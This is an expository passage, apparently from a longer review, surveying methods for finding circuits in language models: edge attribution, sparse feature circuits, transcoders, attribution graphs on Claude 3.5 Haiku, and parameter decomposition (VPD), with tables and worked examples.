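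Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of individual edges. On the Mary-and-John task, their CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen. By then several methods were within 0.02 of a perfect CMD on that task, so it had become a poor way to compare the best methods. Arad and colleagues suggest more detailed comparisons to show when and why each method does well.

### Finding heads without corrupted prompts

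Corrupted prompts take work to design. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Spectral Circuit Analysis, a method that uses paraphrases instead. It starts with 100 examples of a task and five paraphrases of each. For every paraphrase, it computes how the loss on the task would change with each of the model's weights, then averages these gradients over the five versions. Averaging cancels out some of the effects of specific wording.

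The method then takes the attention or MLP weights of one layer at a time and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions along which a set of vectors varies. It keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients. A head scores highly if it has a large share of these directions relative to its number of weights and if the gradients in its layer point in similar directions across examples.

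Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings by corrupting the top-ranked heads and measuring how quickly performance fell. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the rankings did about as well as those of EAP and EAP-IG, or better. On four of the six, they did better than all the EAP variants within the first ten heads. On the Mary-and-John task, the top ten heads were all in the 26-head manual circuit, as were EAP-IG's top ten. Simpler scores from the same gradients, such as their size, did worse, which suggests that the decomposition improves the rankings.

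The comparison with EAP covers only heads. The method doesn't identify which heads feed into which, so it produces a list of components rather than a full circuit. It also leaves out each head's query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends. Zhang and colleagues still needed corrupted prompts to evaluate the rankings, though not to produce them.

### One task, several mechanisms

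Most of these methods average their scores over all the prompts for a task, and so return one circuit even if the model handles different prompts in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the prompts clearly need different circuits. They mixed addition problems with an "entity binding" task, which asks what is in a certain box after the prompt has listed the contents of several. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B and kept 5% of the edges:

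| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked for the other task, but the mixed circuit worked for both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

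The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit remained faithful on the other's variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in seven neither did. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that item but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. One-way transfer is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both directions, because one circuit may contain most of the other.

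Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a separate circuit for each cluster. The resulting circuits were faithful on different prompts. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the model's mechanism changes, since similar scores don't guarantee the same computation.

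### Which steps remain manual

ACDC and its successors automate only the removal of edges. Researchers still choose the task, the prompts, the metric and the kind of node, and they interpret the edges that remain.

Software now automates some of the preparation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, a library that offers 13 discovery algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, through one interface. Six have been tested on several model families, but the developers have validated the other seven only on GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task. Given a template and a dataset, such as questions and answers, the library builds the corrupted prompts and checks that each lines up with its clean prompt. For data with no sensible corrupted version, it offers contextual decomposition and a mask-learning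 method that needs only clean prompts. The user still has to provide data that captures the behaviour and decide what to do with the circuit.

Interpreting the circuit can be the hardest part. In the pronoun example, ACDC produced a graph of heads and MLPs at particular positions. Researchers then inspected where those heads attended in normal runs and did further patching to confirm the route through "is". Edge Pruning removed more than 99.9% of the edges in CodeLlama-13B, but each circuit still had over a thousand. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region by hand and conjectured what it does, but they did not explain the rest.

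## How are circuits made of features found?

A circuit of heads and MLPs shows where a computation happens, but often not what information the parts exchange. An MLP contributes to a huge number of behaviours, and a single head can do unrelated jobs. For example, one head helped complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Splitting the MLPs into neurons doesn't help if the neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron's place in a circuit doesn't show which of its meanings mattered, and ablating the neuron removes all of them.

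Researchers have built circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders and similar networks. These circuits are often easier to interpret, but they have the same faults as the latents, which can miss features, split one feature across several latents, or absorb one feature into the latent for another.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer in Pythia-70M. An SAE only approximates an activation vector h, so they kept the part it missed, ε, as a separate term:

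h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + ε

The reconstruction from the latents zᵢ plus the error ε exactly equals the original activations, so replacing the activations with this sum leaves the model's output unchanged. Each latent and each error becomes a node that a researcher can ablate or patch. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

To find a circuit for subject-verb agreement, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their metric was the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. They estimated the effect of patching each node with integrated gradients and dropped the nodes with small effects. They then scored the edges between the remaining nodes. The score for an edge from u to v is the change in u, times the gradient of v with respect to u, times the gradient of the metric with respect to v.

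For example, if the change in u is −2 and the two gradients are 0.5 and 0.3, the score is −2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.3. If 0.2 of the 0.5 comes from a route through another node, the direct edge's score is only −2 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = −0.18.

Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison favors the latents, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Removing the residual stream's error nodes from the circuits severely disrupted the model. But even with all the error nodes left in place, ablating only a few nodes from a circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

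The comparison also depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs, which have no special meaning in the architecture. Later work on the same benchmark found that about 100 of the MLPs' own neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour. The latents' advantage in size may therefore be much smaller than the comparison of 100 latents with 1,500 neurons suggests.

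Marks and colleagues studied prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". They raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, which left 86 nodes. Some latents detected the number of the subject and promoted matching verbs directly. Others detected the end of the clause about the managers and carried the subject's number to that position. This is a sensible algorithm, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour lay outside the part they could label.

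### Editing a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change how a classifier generalises. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier mostly detected gender.

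They found a circuit of 67 latents for the classifier and inspected the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote words associated with women, and ablated them. The table shows accuracy on the balanced set, including accuracy for whichever of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses) did worst:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
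|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept-based classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

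Choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with balanced data, which the method is meant not to need. People couldn't choose neurons by hand because essentially none were interpretable. The concept-based classifier, whose only input is how closely each text matches a list of concepts, did better on the worst group than either automatic selection.

This is good evidence that the latents were useful for editing this small model. It is weaker evidence about the circuit's structure, because the edit used only the latents and not the edges between them. Gender is also an easy bias to recognise, and a subtler one might not have stood out among the 67 latents.

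### Why transcoders make edges simpler

An edge between two SAE latents on either side of an MLP depends on the input, because the signal passes through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) and a later latent reads its output. If z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, the neuron is off, so the gradient with respect to z₁ is 0 and a small change in z₁ has no effect. If z₂ = 1 instead, the gradient is 1 and the same change passes through in full. A gradient measured on one prompt therefore doesn't describe the connection in general.

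Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by replacing MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, with an encoder vector eᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ for each latent, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its latents then do the work of the MLP's neurons, and what they write goes straight into the residual stream. The direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer is:

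zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the prompt, because the dot product is a virtual weight that is fixed once training ends. When an attention head carries the signal from another position with attention weight a, the contribution is zᵢ × a × (eⱼ · OVdᵢ).

The fixed part can be informative without any prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the embedding of every token by the encoder vector of one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent detects Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

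Transcoder latents don't seem to be less interpretable than SAE latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. The virtual weights still contain interference, but on a single prompt one can ignore the connections from inactive latents.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues developed this approach into a procedure for tracing how a model produces a particular token. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

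The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted MLP output at a layer is the sum of the contributions from latents at that layer and all earlier ones. Ordinary transcoders, with one per layer, often use a new latent at each layer to represent the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders had a seven-step chain of latents that all represented Copenhagen, which the CLT reduced to latents in layer 1.

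Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the top predicted token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers used prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes very easy ones.) For a given prompt, they therefore make two corrections:

- They add an error node at each layer and position to supply whatever the CLT failed to reproduce.
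- They fix the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, at the values from the original model's run.

The corrected model matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

With the attention weights fixed, every edge is linear. An edge's weight is the source latent's strength times the total effect of the latent's decoder directions on the target, through the residual stream and the attention heads. For example, if a latent has strength 4 and writes to two layers before the target, and its decoder directions have dot products of 0.2 and 0.1 with the target's encoder, the edge weight is 4 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2. The weights of a target's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation function. Token embeddings and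 error nodes can also be sources, but error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the entries of:

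A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose latent X supplies half of the input to latent Y, and Y supplies 40% of the input to the output. The path from X through Y then has strength 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If X also has a direct edge of strength 0.1 to the output, its total influence on the output is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges.

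Researchers then group the remaining latents by hand. In a prompt where the model had to make an acronym, three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one node. They tried clustering latents automatically, but no method worked for all the groups they needed.

The last step is to test the graph by changing latents in the original model and checking whether other latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

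### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used a CLT with 30 million latents to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might find the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

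The graph contained two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In the first, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital latents together activated latents that promote "Austin". In the second, the Dallas latents had direct positive edges to "Austin".

The researchers chose their groups before testing them, then pushed the latents in each group to a negative multiple of their normal strength:

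| Group inhibited | Effect on other latents | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas latents weaken, those for naming a capital barely change | Other state capitals |
| Naming a capital | | Words that aren't capitals |

Inhibiting the latents for the word "capital" weakened the ones for naming a capital but left the Texas latents largely unchanged.

The strongest test was to replace the intermediate step. The researchers found latents for California on a matching prompt about Oakland. They then inhibited the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state on the Dallas prompt, but it doesn't show how much the direct route also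 contributed.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some latents estimated the sum, while others computed its last digit. Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a latent for that combination, which promoted sums ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together produced the answer, 95.

The combination latent is necessary because of how latents work. A latent's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so it has the form p(x) + q(y). For any such function:

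[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If a latent with a threshold of zero is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the latent is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from latents for the two numbers. The model needs an intermediate step, at least as the CLT represents it.

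Inhibiting the "ends in 6" latents suppressed the rest of the last-digit route and left the rough estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the "ends in 9" latents should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into two routes better than they support any exact account of how the model combines them.

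Addition also let the researchers check their labels, because they could record each latent's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100. They found that they had mislabelled several latents by relying on examples from ordinary text. For example, they had labelled the latent for adding 6 and 9 as one that detects sums ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be much harder to notice for a subject like harmful requests, which has no such complete set of inputs.

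### What interventions can confirm

Because a CLT latent writes to several layers, Lindsey and colleagues intervene on it by choosing a range of layers and holding the MLP outputs in that range at their modified values. Within the range, direct effects on other latents have to agree with the graph, so the intervention is only a partly independent test of the graph. The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

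The tests in these case studies were also fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of latents, checked the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed, so their results leave out any effect the changes would have had on where heads attend.

Broader tests gave mixed results. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent. Making the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model produced effects one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so a long chain in a graph is less reliable than a single edge.

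### How much the graphs explain

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. A related measure, completeness, gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than errors. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reported these scores for graphs built from 10 million latents:

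| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. If 80% of the input at each step comes from sources other than errors, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT's higher score therefore comes partly from skipping steps, which is an advantage only if the model skips them too.

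The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

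When a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although a latent can matter because something switched it off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find this mechanism.

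### Can connections predict a latent's effect?

Two latents can look alike but have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compared two latents that were active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to green-related text and directly promoted green-related tokens. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect. The second latent's strongest connections led to latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the question was "What is the hex value of green?", inhibiting this latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

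To see whether connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Only one latent in each group changed the model's answer when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, with connections scored by virtual weight and joint activity. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average:

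| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped more than promoted tokens did, but the predictions were still poor. The sample was also small, and every group contained exactly one right answer, unlike in an ordinary investigation. The usual description of a latent, based on the texts that activate it, was barely better than chance at identifying the latent that mattered. Anyone who labels the nodes of a graph this way also needs to test the nodes' effects.

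### Adding attention patterns

Fixing the attention weights makes the edges linear, but it leaves out why a head attended where it did. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph had an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but didn't explain why the model attended there. This is a step backwards from the older analysis of induction heads, which did explain why they attend where they do.

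Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents. They wrote the residual stream at each position as a sum of SAE latents. Multiplying out the score between a query position and a key position then gives one term for each pair, where latent i is active at the query position and latent j at the key position:

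zᵢzⱼ × (dᵢᵀQᵀKdⱼ)

If both latents have strength 2 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 to the score. The score also includes terms for biases and for the SAEs' errors. With 100 latents active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by the size of their contribution and inspect the largest.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry each edge. This is difficult with transcoders, because a signal can pass through heads in several layers before it reaches its target. With 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through one of the heads or none, so there are 13 options at each layer and 371,293 routes through five layers. They therefore put SAE latents on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. The drawback is that signals once again pass through the MLPs' own neurons, and the edges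 through MLPs are no longer linear.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts or uncles. Other heads had already copied the information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". They seemed to do this because a first name was attending to a title, not just to the previous token, although the researchers didn't analyse the role of position. When the researchers inhibited the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name in 3–10% of the heads, and only in the calculation of attention scores, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

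The method also explained part of how the model answers a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. Certain heads attended to the correct option because a "correct answer" latent was active there. Moving this latent's activity to another option changed the model's answer. But error nodes obscured much of how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

In another case, the model had to answer whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not. Replacing yellow latents with red ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question.

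These explanations are incomplete. An attention weight depends on how a position's score compares with the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words. The method calculates these negative contributions but doesn't automatically identify the important ones.

### Open tools

Outside researchers can build attribution graphs with the open-source library circuit-tracer, or in a web browser through the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced open-source CLTs and a web interface update that lets users test a graph with interventions. Neuronpedia (2026) later added graphs that include attention, using methods from the research group OpenMOSS.

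Training the transcoders takes much more computing power than using them. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on one H100 chip would take about 210 hours with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,800 hours with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers an open library for training CLTs at scale and building graphs from them.

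Large graphs can also exceed a computer's memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used circuit-tracer, computed incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential latents on each prompt. To reduce manual labour, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster latents into labelled groups after the graph is built.

### A different route to the same output

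A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's outputs, but it may not use the same mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this problem using a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs exactly, with two neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned units almost identical to these neurons.

Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The faithful solution needs three active latents for p, but a memorised one needs only one, such as:

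z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes z × (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent of this kind. The latents for the first three inputs also shifted so that they were inactive on p. The transcoder still gave the right output for p, but computed it in the wrong way. In the original layer, a small increase in x₁ changes only the first output, but with the memorised latent it changes the first three.

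Olah also tested a remedy on this example, adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs. The penalty removed the memorised latent, though some of the others remained slightly distorted. An exact match may not be desirable in a real model, because neurons shared between features add small derivatives that serve no purpose. Olah describes the results as very preliminary.

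CLTs can go wrong in another way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that they can turn several steps into one. The paper uses a small Boolean network with known weights. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The network works in two steps:

- The first layer computes ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1) and the same for c and d. One neuron in each pair outputs 1 if its two inputs differ.
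- The second layer adds up the four results and computes ReLU(sum − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A CLT can avoid the second step with latents that each recognise one full combination of inputs, such as:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 otherwise. Four such latents cover every case where the answer is true, and each can write the results for both layers at once. The trained CLT learned a solution like this. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents were ever active. Its circuit therefore leaves out the original network's second step, which breaks when the first layer's results are removed.

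The sparsity penalty encourages this solution because it depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder directions. If a latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.41. Two separate latents that each write one such direction have a total length of 2. Having an active latent write to another layer therefore increases the penalty less than activating a new latent there.

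The same bias seems to appear in language models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B continues the text of a common software licence. The CLT's graph suggested that the model had memorised the text, whereas the per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering those latents also changed the verb form in a newly written licence, so the model seems to use them. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer graph could contain other steps that the model doesn't use.

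Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* got similarly mixed results on GPT-2's greater-than task. The CLT revealed interesting structure with little guidance, but there were hints that it divided the mechanism differently from earlier analyses.

Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated the objection. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the CLT's graph left this out. They acknowledged that if the model does this, the CLT is unfaithful. They hoped that varied training data and the need to match every layer, not only the final output, would limit such differences. Olah similarly argues that, for transcoders in general, matching the model after each step leaves less room for a different algorithm.

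The Boolean network weakens this reply, at least for CLTs, because the CLT matched both layers exactly and still skipped a step. Interventions are a better defence, but they mainly expose proposed steps that the model doesn't use, as swapping Texas for California could have done. If a CLT leaves out a step that the model does use, the researcher has no latent to change.

One possible fix is to penalise each decoder direction separately, which would remove the lower penalty for writing to several layers. Another is to limit how many layers a latent can write to. Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their procedure also works with per-layer transcoders or even neurons, so researchers can build a second graph and investigate where the two differ.

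## Can the weights themselves be split, or trained, into separate mechanisms?

A transcoder is a separate network with its own weights, so it can reproduce a layer's output through a different computation from the one the layer uses. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the model's own weight matrices into simpler parts. Weight-sparse training produces a new model with nearly all its weights at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain. Both methods are attempts to avoid the interference weights that make connections between overlapping features hard to interpret.

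### Writing a matrix as a sum of parts

The simplest part is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. Applied to an activation vector x, it computes the dot product v · x and outputs that multiple of u. The vector v therefore determines what the part reads, and u determines what it writes. A decomposition expresses a weight matrix W as:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here Δ is whatever the parts leave over. The number of parts can exceed the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions W can write to. This matters when features share dimensions. Take the three feature directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example, and a matrix that copies the plane unchanged. That matrix is the identity, I, and it has rank two, but it splits into three parts with one for each feature:

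I = (2/3)(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ)

It also splits into two parts along the axes, and in endless other ways, so a method needs some way to choose. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a separate network to predict the importance g of every part at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A part with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. A part with g = 1 has to stay. Training then adjusts the parts and the importances to meet four conditions:

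- **The parts add up to the original weights.** A penalty keeps Δ small, and the method treats Δ as always removable.
- **Each input needs few parts.** A second penalty grows with the importances.
- **The other parts are removable in any combination.** Training multiplies each part by g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1, and penalises the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones.
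- **Each part is simple.** Its rank is one, and a further penalty discourages parts that do several jobs.

The third condition is the most important because, without it, one could invent a separate part for each training example that reproduces the model's output on that example, then add one more part to make the total correct. Keeping only the relevant part would give perfect predictions but reveal nothing about how the model works. The condition rules this out because the parts for other examples may be switched on at the same time, which would spoil the output.

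Removing all the unneeded parts at once is a weaker test, because their effects can cancel. In the 120-degree example, suppose only feature 1 is active, so x = w₁. The parts for features 2 and 3 contribute −w₂/3 and −w₃/3. Removing both leaves (2/3)w₁, which is too short but points in the right direction. Removing only the part for feature 2 tilts the output by about 19 degrees.

The last penalty is there because a single rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated computations, for example one when v · x is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. If a part is fully important on s tokens, this penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). Before scaling by the constant, the penalty is about 9,970 for one part important on 1,000 tokens, but about 8,970 in total for two parts important on 500 tokens each. Splitting the part therefore lowers the penalty, even though the total importance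 stays the same.

### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues' *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version of this method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part was as large as the whole model, so a thousand parts would take as much memory as a thousand models. APD used attributions, which estimate each part's influence, to select the parts needed for each input. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some with features in superposition.

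Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced these large parts with rank-one matrices. It also replaced the attributions with learned importances, which it tested by choosing r at random. Shi and colleagues explain that, with these changes, the method needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. But each rank-one part lies within one weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices must be assembled from several parts. SPD's developers already knew the right groups in their toy models, and they left a general grouping method for later.

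Random removals were too weak a test for language models because they seldom included the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimiser could choose values of r that made the predictions worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful values of r during training and adjusts the parts to withstand them. It also adds the penalty on frequently used parts and a way to group parts across matrices, although the researchers rarely needed the groups because most single parts were interpretable.

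### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 parts. Only 9,972 parts had an average importance above one in a million, and the model needed an average of 205 parts per token.

The table shows how well the parts predict text. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute at which that model predicted equally well:

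| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The number of parts VPD used did not depend on the number available. With half, one, two and four times the original number of parts, 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of active latents rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. This suggests that VPD avoids feature splitting. In a comparison of output directions between a small and a large dictionary, 57% of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder had several close matches in the larger one, versus 2.7% for VPD.

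VPD finds a stable number of parts, but the parts themselves vary with the random starting point. Across starting points, their write directions had an average best-match similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a circuit made of these parts is one of several possible descriptions.

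VPD's main advantage over transcoders in reproducing the model's MLPs with few active units is robustness to different test conditions, rather than accuracy. VPD appeared more accurate at first, but it trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's output. The best transcoders trained on the final predictions increased the loss less than VPD did, as long as the test conditions matched those of training. One group of transcoders trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by as little as 0.18, but the increase was around 3 when each transcoder instead received activations that the earlier transcoders had altered. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all the conditions tested.

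That robustness has limits. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for harmful ways to remove supposedly unneeded parts. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. By comparison, guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8.

Even a good decomposition can be expected to fail this way to some extent. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms each contribute a little interference, and these contributions normally cancel in part. An optimiser can remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones. To keep it from exploiting the noise in a single text, the researchers required it to choose one set of values for a batch of 128 texts. The parts still failed badly, and the researchers think much greater robustness is possible. They don't know how much robustness would be enough to combine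 explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model.

### Attention spread over several heads

Circuit-finding algorithms usually treat an attention head as one unit, but a VPD part of a query or key matrix can span every head in its layer. Splitting both matrices also splits the attention score. Ignoring the effect of distance, a query part q and a key part k together contribute this to the score between positions i and j in a given head:

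(v_q · xᵢ)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · xⱼ)

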